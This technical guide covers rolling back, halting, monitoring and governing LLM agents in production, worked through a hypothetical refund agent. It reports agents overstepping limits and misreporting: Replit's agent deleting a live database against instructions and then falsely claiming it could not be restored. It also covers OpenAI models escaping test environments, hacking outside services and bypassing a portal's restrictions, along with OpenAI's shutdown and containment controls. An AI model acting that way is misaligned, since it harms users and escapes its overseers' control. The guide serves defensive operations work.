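Release 43 of the refund agent has passed its 1% canary and now serves 10% of customers, handling about 2,000 refunds a day. A sale begins with a new discount code. Release 43 has a shorter prompt than release 42 and ignores the code, so it refunds $40 for scarves that customers bought for $30. By the time an engineer confirms the fault, 300 customers have received $10 too much, and more refunds are in progress. The agent has also saved notes such as "discount codes don't affect refunds".

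Putting the old prompt back changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't recover the $3,000 or delete the notes. Release 42 may even read those notes and start overpaying too. The team therefore has four separate jobs:

| Job | What the shop does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Halt current runs | Refuses further model and tool calls from release 43 | Payments already on their way |
| Withdraw permissions | Cancels release 43's key to the payment service | Promises the agent has already made |
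| Restore the old version | Sends new sessions to release 42 | The overpayments and the false notes |
| Repair side effects | Corrects the payments, notes and messages | Whatever customers have already read or spent |

An agent that moves money needs all four. For a chatbot that only writes text, restoring the old version is most of the work, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

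### Halting runs and withdrawing permissions

The controlling code should check a stop flag before every model call and every tool call. If it checked only at the start of a session, a long run could continue for an hour after the order to stop. Killing the program is faster but may interrupt a run between a payment and its confirmation, leaving the team unsure whether the customer has the money. The shop could let each run stop at its next check and kill any still going after a minute.

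Withdrawing permissions protects the shop if the halt fails, because the payment service can reject release 43's key even if the controlling code never reads the flag. Each release needs its own key, because cancelling one shared by releases 42 and 43 would stop refunds for every customer.

Telling the agent to stop is much weaker than either measure. In July 2025, The Register and Fortune reported that an agent from Replit, which builds and runs software for customers, had deleted an application's live database after being told to make no further changes. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin's instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the database.

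The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried one and reported that it worked. An agent's statement about what can be recovered can be wrong, like any other model output, so a team should check the backups directly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post on X. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and pointed to its one-click restore for a whole project. The company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it removes the permission that made the deletion possible.

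### Restoring every part together

Suppose release 43 also changed the refund tool. The old tool paid refunds immediately, while the new one prepares a refund and pays it only after a second call to confirm. The new prompt explains both steps. If the team restores only the old prompt, the agent will prepare refunds, never confirm them, and tell customers that the money is on its way, all without a failed call. The team should instead restore every part listed in the release record, then check the version number and run the discounted-scarf test in a new session.

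Stored data can prevent the shop from restoring an earlier release. If release 43 has converted customers' notes to a new format, release 42 can't read them. The usual remedy is to make such changes in stages. The shop first releases a version that reads both formats. It starts writing the new format only when it no longer expects to return to a version that can't read it. It can likewise keep the old refund tool running beside the new one for a few weeks.

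A saved release also stops working when the provider retires its model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The old prompt with a newer model is a new release, which the shop should build and test during the notice period so that it always has at least one older version it can restore. If no such version exists, the shop can fall back on a plain refund form or its staff. Alenezi recommends similar, simpler fallbacks, such as fixed rules and stored responses, when a model's output fails the system's checks.

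### Half-finished tasks

Release 42 shouldn't simply continue release 43's conversations, because the transcript may already contain the claim that the customer is due $40, and a model that reads the claim may repeat it. If release 43 hasn't requested a refund yet, release 42 can restart from the customer's messages alone and look up the order again.

If release 43 has requested a refund and the outcome is unknown, the team must check with the payment service before doing anything else. The idempotency key, which prevents duplicate payments, must be tied to the return, not to the run or the release. Otherwise the service will treat release 42's request as new and pay the customer twice. Even with the right key, the service may treat release 42's request for $30 as a repeat of the earlier one for $40 and send back the old confirmation. Release 42 would then wrongly tell the customer to expect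 $30 unless it read the recorded amount.

Some customers will have received their money but no message. Release 42 or a member of staff can write to them, again using the payment record instead of the old conversation.

### Repairing side effects

A compensating action offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Developers define one for each step in advance. Suppose an agent is exchanging a scarf for a more expensive one. It reserves the new scarf (*T*₁), charges the price difference (*T*₂) and books a courier (*T*₃). If the booking fails, the system refunds the difference (*C*₂) and then releases the reserved scarf (*C*₁). The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Database engineers call this a saga.

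A compensating action can fail too, for example because the customer's card has expired, so it needs its own idempotency key and its own entry in the trace. Some actions have no compensating action. If the shop emails a customer's address to a stranger, it can apologise but can't undo the disclosure. Such actions should run either after every step that might fail or only with a person's approval.

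To find the 300 overpayments, the shop searches the payment records for refunds by release 43 that exceed what the customer paid. The agent's messages are unreliable for this because they may contain the same errors as the refunds. Collecting the money would take 30 hours of staff time, at six minutes per customer. At $40 an hour, the shop would spend $1,200 to recover at most $3,000 from people who did nothing wrong, so it might reasonably write the money off. If the fault had underpaid customers, the shop would have to pay them what they were owed. A script that corrects hundreds of accounts can also contain mistakes, so the team should try it on a few accounts first.

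Restoring the agent's memory from a snapshot taken before release 43 would remove the false notes, but also every good note that release 42 has written since. If each note is labeled with the number of the release that wrote it, the team can delete only release 43's notes, but it then has to look for notes that release 42 wrote after reading a false one. If each release has its own copy of the memory, the team can discard release 43's copy.

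### Rehearsing a rollback

An untested rollback may fail because the engineer on duty doesn't have a required password or because someone has deleted the saved release. The shop can rehearse a halt and rollback in its isolated test environment. The team starts 50 runs, plants a $40 refund and a false note, orders a halt, and records the time of the last tool call. It then restores release 42, finishes the interrupted tasks, corrects the refund, and searches for anything left over.

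The live system may differ from the test environment, so the team should also practise halting and restoring a 1% canary at a quiet hour. They can use the measured halt time to estimate how many refunds the agent would pay before it stopped. At full traffic, it pays about 830 an hour, so a halt that takes ten minutes would let through nearly 140.

### When the old version is worse too

A rollback helps only if the old version still works. As Alenezi points out, a version that met its requirements at release can later fail them, even if nobody has changed it, because its inputs have changed. The requirements may also change.

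Suppose the payment company starts to require a reason code with every refund, which release 43 supplies but release 42 doesn't. Rolling back would fix the overpayments on discounted orders but stop all refunds. The team can discover this by running release 42 on that day's requests, blocking its payments but checking them against the payment company's current rules. The team might then keep release 43, withdraw its permission to refund discounted orders, and send those to staff until a fix is ready. If both versions fail in the same way, the cause probably lies outside the release, and restoring the old one would waste time.

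In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (November 2026) tested a set of rules for making such choices automatically. They studied machine-learning models in general, such as one that predicts whether a flight will be late, and not agents that call tools. These models lose accuracy when the relation between their inputs and the correct answers changes (*concept drift*). The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data.

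The RAR system retrains a model only when a detector reports drift, correct answers are available for at least 70% of the examples in the training window, and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but any of these conditions isn't met, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model.

RAR first gives a retrained model 20% of cases and then all of them, while keeping the old model ready. It rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by a set margin, or does worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also rolls back if the input data look corrupted, because a model retrained on corrupted data has learned from errors. After a rollback for corrupted data, RAR blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row are clean or a time limit expires. After a rollback for poor accuracy, the block on retraining can end early if the restored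 model's accuracy falls sharply.

RAR never rolls back just because the new and old models disagree. If the correct answers have reversed, a good new model will disagree with the outdated one on nearly every case, so rolling back on disagreement would reject the models the team needs.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR with six other policies on 13 data streams, eight real and five with deliberately added changes. A policy earned a point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback. The penalty for an alert was a twentieth of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was a fifth. The researchers expected RAR to do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere and much better in difficult conditions.

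When the score penalized a retraining only as much as one wrong prediction, a policy that retrained either on a fixed schedule or whenever the detector reported drift had the best average score on every stream, although several policies tied on one stream. Removing the canary, and therefore rollback, raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams. Keeping an outdated model can also lower the score. On a stream of 581,012 forest records, a model that nobody updated scored about 237,000, compared with 372,000 for RAR and 401,000 for retraining at every detection.

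RAR did better when the penalty for retraining equaled that of 100 wrong predictions, beating retraining at every detection on five streams and scheduled retraining on six. On four streams, it beat both policies and doing nothing over some range of penalties. It also retrained unnecessarily, before any real drift, only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained at every detection. But on the stream of corrupted data designed to show the value of rollback, RAR rolled back and still did worse than the policies that simply retrained.

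Delay is one likely reason for the weak results. With the default settings, RAR waits for about 2,690 cases before it can retrain, and the two canary stages take another 3,700. If conditions change again within those 6,390 cases, the new model is out of date before RAR approves it.

The scoring also counts every mistake equally, and none of the mistakes is irreversible. For the shop, one leaked address is worse than many clumsy replies, so the study doesn't justify dropping canaries or rollback. It does give the shop good reason not to assume the old version is harmless, so the shop should estimate how much harm another week of release 42 would do before going back to it.

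### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has had to halt agents still running inside its own research systems. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its policy on dangerous capabilities.

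OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to the hack. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a restricted way to run code and reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

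In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Forlini adds that the company had not yet published a full technical account of the hack, which made it hard to judge whether the new protections were adequate.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. A research model trying to answer a question found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable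 models, and said it would resume after checking its fixes and testing them against further simulated attacks. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

Stopping a model does not help outsiders it has already affected. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities were told only in September.

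OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the system works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay arises because recent permissions stay in a cache for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from research jobs until Control Room recovers. The system covers every research job that uses OpenAI's frontier models, while the company's public products have separate emergency controls.

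At full traffic, the shop handles about eight refunds in 35 seconds and about 2,100 in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. Refusing the model's next request also wouldn't stop a command that a tool is already carrying out, so the agent still needs tight permissions even if it can be halted quickly.

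OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines these measures. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for gaps. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Stopping the job therefore no longer depends on a human decision in the situation that caused the September pause. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release.

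OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries already use them. The shop could write a small one for the claim that release 43 can't pay out more than $10,000 in a day. Its evidence would be the limit in the refund tool's code, the test that checks the limit on every commit, and the results of the last rehearsal.

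The behaviour of a frontier model is much harder to argue about, because no line of code limits it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

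## Watching agents in production

A team can halt or roll back an agent only after somebody notices a problem. Release 43 ignored the discount code, and 300 customers received too much money before an engineer confirmed the fault. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary monitoring tools cover latency, memory and errors but not correctness, drift or wasteful loops of tool calls.

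### What to record and what to remove

A trace should record the input and output of every step. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agents, gives the example of a refund handled by several agents. One agent checks the policy and approves a refund for a defective product. It labels the fields in its answer "reason" and "amount", but the agent that calls the payment service needs a "refund reason code". The payment service rejects the request because a field is missing, so the error appears in the payment step although its cause is in the policy step. An engineer without the policy agent's output would probably look for the fault in the wrong place.

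The shop should record how each session ended, as well as its steps and release number. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the agent's memory and its environment's state at each step, so the team can return to a point before the fault. Huo and colleagues advise keeping traces at least as long as the rollout lasts and indexing them by task, date and outcome. Complaints about the refund agent can arrive ten days after a session, so deleting traces after a week would make some impossible to investigate.

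The shop should remove personal data from traces before storing them, as with recordings made for replay. But replacing every address with the same word would hide some serious faults. For example, if the agent emails one customer's address to another, the reviewer needs to see that two customers were involved. The shop can use numbered placeholders, such as ADDRESS-1 and ADDRESS-2, and keep the key that links them to real people in a separate store with tighter access. It should leave amounts, dates and product names alone, because most checks depend on them.

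### Random and targeted samples

The refund agent handles 50,000 sessions a day, far more than people can read. Suppose it makes a mistake about money or policy in 2,500 of them (5%). Automatic rules flag 2,000 sessions as suspicious, and 1,000 of those contain a real mistake. The other 1,500 mistakes are in the 48,000 sessions that no rule flagged.

A reviewer who reads only flagged sessions will find that half of them failed, ten times the true rate. Dividing the 1,000 flagged failures by all 50,000 sessions gives 2%, which is too low. Both numbers also depend on the rules. If the team halves the false flags by rewriting a rule, the failure rate among flagged sessions rises from 50% to 67%, although the agent hasn't changed.

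A random sample avoids this bias. In 500 randomly chosen sessions, the reviewer would find about 25 failures, giving a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 7.3% for the failure rate. The sample must include sessions that crashed or that the customer abandoned, or the estimate will leave out some of the worst runs. But random sampling is inefficient for finding failures to study, since 500 flagged sessions would contain about 250.

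The shop can combine flagged and unflagged sessions in one estimate if it records how it chose each session. Suppose 2,000 of 50,000 sessions were flagged, and the reviewer finds 50 failures in 100 flagged sessions and 12 in 400 unflagged ones. Scaling each failure rate to the size of its group gives 1,000 failures among the flagged sessions (50% of 2,000) and 1,440 among the rest (3% of 48,000), for an overall rate of 4.9%. Dividing the 62 observed failures by the 500 sessions read would give 12.4%, which is too high because flagged sessions are overrepresented in the sample. Reading 500 traces takes 25 hours at three minutes each, so the shop might do this once a month and read a much smaller random sample every day.

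### Signals and what they miss

| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome, such as a refund compared with the amount paid | Seconds after the action | Refunds the agent wrongly refused, since there is no payment to check |
| Repeated steps | During the run | An agent that makes its mistake on the first attempt |
| Unusual tool use | During the run | A wrong judgement followed by the usual calls |
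| Cost | At the end of the run | Cheap mistakes, such as skipping the policy |
| Handovers to staff | Minutes to hours | An agent that is confident and wrong |
| Complaints | Days | Mistakes in the customer's favour, and customers who give up |
| LLM-judge scores | Minutes, or overnight if the shop grades in batches | Errors that look plausible in the trace |

Some of these signals can improve when the agent gets worse. An agent that stops reading the policy costs less per session, and one that stops recognising difficult cases hands fewer of them to staff. The shop should therefore investigate sharp falls in cost and handovers as well as rises.

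Rules about tool use work well when the business has a definite order of steps. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, but a simple rule requiring confirmation before cancellation would detect the mistake. In their other example, an agent handling expenses classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The sequence of calls is the same as for a real conference, so only a grader that understands the receipt can detect the error.

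An LLM judge can read every session, but its mistakes distort the failure rate it reports. If it catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, it will report 8.75% when the true rate is 5%. If the shop has measured both error rates against its staff's verdicts, it can correct the reported rate by calculating (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), which gives 5%. The correction doesn't show which failed sessions were really bad.

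Early warning matters most when an agent's action can't be undone. Wang and colleagues tested this with 32 small tasks, including order processing, each run three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they altered one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. Repairs made after the run ended brought 99% of the runs to the correct final state, but only 50% avoided an unsafe action, because changing the wrong order left a permanent record. When a monitor could interrupt the agent partway through, 87.5% of the runs avoided an unsafe action.

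The monitor detected all 72 faults and interrupted none of the 24 clean runs. It would probably do worse on a live agent, because the researchers planted the faults and most runs had one. With only 24 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%, which would mean more than 5,000 needless interruptions a day in the shop. The shop could start by letting such a monitor interrupt a run only before a refund and having it flag everything else.

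### Detecting a rise in the failure rate

The failure rate can rise without a new release. *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel held in October 2026 by the software development news site InfoQ, lists semantic and embedding drift among the problems that can cause significant errors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and many retrieval indexes search by comparing embeddings. If the documents or the model that produces the embeddings change, the agent may start to retrieve the wrong part of the refund policy without reporting an error.

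Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating production monitoring as statistical process control, the set of methods factories use to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. The team running the agent picks a score, learns its normal behaviour, and uses a rule to detect a lasting departure from it. One of the oldest such rules is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954.

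Suppose a member of staff grades 20 random sessions a day, which takes an hour. At the normal failure rate of 5%, there is one failure a day on average. The shop wants to know if the rate rises to 15%, or three a day. The score on day *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the number of failures that day and *k* is the number the shop subtracts. The shop sets *k* at two, halfway between one and three. If it subtracted only the expected one failure, ordinary bad luck would set off an alarm every few weeks. The maximum resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long good spell can't hide a later rise. An alarm follows when the score reaches 4:

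| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20 sessions | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

No single day here looks disastrous, but the excess adds up and the alarm comes on day 8. A lower threshold would have raised it on day 6. The price is more false alarms:

| Rule | Average time between false alarms at 5% | Average delay after a rise to 10% | Average delay after a rise to 15% |
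|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches 2 | 50 days | 6 days | 2.4 days |
| Score reaches 3 | 197 days | 10 days | 3.4 days |
| Score reaches 4 | 785 days | 15 days | 4.4 days |
| Five failures in one day, with no running score | 389 days | 23 days | 5.9 days |

With a threshold of 4, the cumulative sum does better on all three measures than waiting for one very bad day. Its advantage is largest for small shifts. According to a table from JMP, a maker of statistics software, a cumulative-sum chart takes 38 samples on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation in measurements that follow a bell curve, while a chart that tests each sample separately takes 155.

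These delays are still long for a busy agent. A rise from 5% to 15% adds 5,000 bad sessions a day, or an average of about 22,000 before an alarm at a threshold of 4. Grading more sessions would help, as would applying the same method to checks that cost almost nothing to run. Code can compare all 20,000 daily refunds with the amounts paid, so the shop could update the score for that check every few minutes.

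A threshold that works for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) took rules developed on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The cumulative-sum rule detected 6 of 18 planted drifts in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler threshold rule, using a different score, detected 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations. The shop should therefore remeasure the normal failure rate after each release and adjust *k* and the threshold to match.

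An alarm shows only that the measured rate has changed. The cause could be the agent, a new mix of requests after Christmas, or the person or model doing the grading. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes LLM judges as the most common way to monitor drift, but a judge's provider can change its model too. If the judge grades the same 100 old traces every week, a shift in its grades would reveal such a change. If the grades are stable, the team can compare the release record, the index and the kinds of request with those from before the rise.

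### Detecting an unannounced model change

The team can also check directly whether a model has changed by sending it the same short questions on a schedule and comparing the answers. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in ChatGPT by testing different versions on several benchmarks. But those versions were already known to be different, and such testing takes thousands of queries. Later methods cost much less and look for changes in a model whose name stays the same.

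*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether the model behind an API has changed. The test sends the single letter "x" as the prompt and asks for one token in reply. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares two batches of replies. It averages each token's log probability within each batch, takes the absolute difference between the batches, and averages these differences over all the tokens. It then shuffles the replies between the batches many times. If the shuffled batches almost never differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

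In tests on altered copies of small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

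*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's visible output to detect changes, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but for a few inputs two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer varies. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

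The researchers find such inputs by trying many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They then send five of these prompts three times a day. If an unchanged model splits its answers evenly between two tokens, it gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, but it does so on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 days. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

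The shop can't use this method on claude-sonnet-5-5, because that model rejects a temperature of zero. It can still compare ordinary answers, for example by sending the model the same customer message 100 times a week and counting how often the model calls each tool first. Suppose the model looks up the order first in 90 of 100 replies one week and in 70 the next, and reads the policy first in the rest. Randomly reassigning the 200 replies to the two weeks would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 tries. Either order is acceptable, so the result is evidence of a change but not of harm. The shop would then run its regression tests on the unchanged release.

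A few probes can miss a fault that affects only some of the provider's servers. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If the provider had routed each request at random, three probes sent at that peak would all have missed the faulty servers 59% of the time.

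### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a person has confirmed a failure, the team needs to find its cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. The decisive error comes at step 16, when another agent leaves one film out of a comparison. The wrong number appears at step 19, when the system reports five shared films instead of six.

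Automated failure attribution means having a model find the step that caused a failure. When researchers introduced the main benchmark, Who&When, in 2025, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in 14.2%, according to *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark with simple prompts. DeFA is more structured. It has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace how each suspicious step affected the result.

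| Method | Traces | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | Who&When, short (9 steps on average) | 65% | 52% |
| Simple prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | Who&When, long (29 steps on average) | 68% | 36% |
| Simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | Who&When, long | 79% | 39% |
| DeFA, using GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all 184 | 72% | 53% |
| DeFA, using GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | 85% | 80% |

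The long-trace scores seem to come from only 28 cases, so the two models differ there by a single trace. The drop from short to long traces is more convincing, because all five commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested showed it.

DeFA's 80% on Who&When Pro is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because simple prompts already found about 70% of the steps on that benchmark with the same model, compared with 18% to 32% on the original. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failure in Who&When Pro was made by inserting one error into a successful run. This gives each trace a well-founded correct answer, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. The errors may also have been easier to spot in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the system located the altered step in all 72 faulty runs. Even on Who&When Pro, DeFA named the right type of error only 41% of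 the time.

The shop can use such a tool to decide where to start reading. On the original benchmark, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the decisive error 72% of the time, which would save a lot of reading on a 100-step trace. The refund agent's traces are short enough for a person to read in full. In either case, the team should test the diagnosis by replaying the run with the suspected step corrected. If the refund is still wrong, either the team has corrected the wrong step or there is a second fault.

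The team then saves the customer's message, the order and the policy as they were at the time, replaces the personal details, and records the correct result. The new test should fail repeatedly on the release that made the mistake and pass on the corrected one. If it passes on both, it hasn't reproduced the fault, perhaps because the cause was a note in the agent's memory that nobody saved.

Huo and colleagues recommend linking every user report to its trace and prioritizing the failures that are most frequent or most harmful to the business. The shop can then also check which signals had flagged the session before the customer complained. If none had, the team should look for a rule that would have flagged it, and test that rule on a random sample of old sessions before using it. A rule that catches the known failure but also flags 3% of normal sessions would add about 1,500 traces a day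 to the review queue.

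## Agents that change themselves after release

Release 43 of the refund agent changed its own later behaviour when it saved the false note about discount codes, and nobody tested or approved the change. Agents can also write reusable instructions for themselves, and companies now sell software that rewrites an agent's prompt based on its traces. These methods can correct mistakes faster than a developer would, but they can also bypass every gate the team has built.

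### Memories, skills and rewritten prompts

An agent's memory can change its behaviour with no developer involved. *Microsoft Power Apps MCP Server Now Teaches Itself From User Corrections* describes a feature for agents that enter data into business software. When a user corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and applies it to similar tasks later. Over time, it combines corrections into patterns for the whole organisation. That may work well in a finance department, where employees make the corrections. But the shop's users are customers, and one who falsely claims that gift-card purchases qualify for cash could teach the agent to overpay everyone.

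An agent can also acquire skills, which are files of instructions that it loads in full only when a task needs them. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that writes such files. In the paper's example, a customer cancels a $33 order after four hours, and a support agent promises a full refund. The policy in the agent's prompt sets a $5 cancellation fee after two hours, so the refund should have been $28. Other traces from the same week contain the same mistake.

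The tool has a model draw lessons from a sample of traces and support each lesson with quotations. It drops any quotation it can't find in the trace, and any lesson left with no quotations. A planner then decides which skills to add or change. On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, the resulting skills raised scores by an average of 9.2 points. If a team has no grader of its own, the tool writes a rubric. That rubric gave the right direction of change in 31 of 35 runs, so it would sometimes mislead a team that relied on it alone.

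A third method searches for a better version of the whole configuration. In Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a model reads traces from evaluations, works out why the agent scored poorly, and proposes changes to its instructions, skills, tool definitions or choice of model. The optimizer then scores and ranks the proposals.

### Which changes need a test

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (November 2026) counts any proposed lasting change to an agent's configuration, including its memory, as a candidate, whoever or whatever produced it. Taken literally, this would mean testing every note that a customer prefers email. The shop could instead decide by asking whom the change affects:

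| Change | How the shop treats it |
|---|---|
| A note that one customer prefers email, used only for that customer | Ordinary data |
| A note that affects how the agent treats other customers | New candidate |
| A new or edited skill | New candidate |
| A rewritten prompt or tool description | New candidate |
| A new rule about what the agent should remember | New candidate |

A note about one customer can still do harm if it says the customer always gets the list price back. The shop can prevent this by letting the agent store only certain facts, such as language or contact method, and no amounts or rules. The team can hold shared notes in a queue and test a week's worth together as one candidate.

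### How a useless change passes

Software that proposes changes automatically can make far more attempts than a developer. Suppose it proposes 20 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of passing the gate by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With one such attempt a day, the chance is about 95% after 60 days. The arithmetic is the same as for a gate with 20 checks, except that the error is now accepting a useless change instead of blocking a good release.

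The winner's score is also misleadingly high. If 20 versions each have a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, the best of them will score about 95 on average. A team that saw only that score would think the optimizer had improved the agent by five points.

Using the same tasks every time makes the problem worse. An optimizer bases new instructions on the tasks that failed, so its later candidates may have much more than a 5% chance of passing, even if they don't help with any other tasks. Running each task more often reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a prompt tailored to those tasks.

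Fresh test data removes that advantage. Lonkar recommends one pool of tasks for developing changes, another for choosing among them, and a third, the audit pool, for a final test of the chosen candidate. The team must freeze the candidate before drawing the audit tasks. If the optimizer uses the result to revise the candidate, those tasks are no longer fresh, and the revised version needs new ones. The shop can draw on 50,000 new requests a day, but someone must still establish the correct result for each one used as a test.

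Even if each test uses fresh data, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless changes will pass by luck. The team therefore also needs an error budget, which limits the total chance of accepting a bad change across all attempts. If it plans 20 attempts and wants a total of 5%, it can allow each a 0.25% chance instead of 5%. This stricter limit requires larger tests, so detecting a rise from 80% to 90% takes 418 runs of each version instead of 215.

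Lonkar's method doesn't require the team to know the number of attempts in advance. Candidate *j* gets a share of the budget proportional to 1/*j*². With a 5% budget, the first candidate gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the process continues. The count must not restart after a rejection or a rollback. If every candidate got the first one's 3%, 20 useless changes would have a 46% chance of producing at least one winner.

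### Lonkar's acceptance test

The test runs the candidate and a comparison version on the same tasks, with scores from 0 to 1. The candidate must beat the version now in use by a set margin on at least one main objective and stay within a tolerated loss on every protected ability. However high its scores, it must also pass mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions.

Tests of protected abilities compare the agent with a fixed reference version, so small losses can't build up unnoticed. Replacing the reference requires a separate test with its own tolerated loss. If the shop tolerates a loss of 2 points from the current reference and tolerated a loss of 1 point each of the three times it replaced the reference, the agent may be at most 5 points worse than the original.

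The test also corrects for a biased grader. On a separate calibration sample, both the usual grader and a more trusted procedure, such as careful human review, score the two versions. The cautious estimate of the real gain is

*L* = *d̄* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *w̄* − √(8 ln(1/*c*)/*m*)

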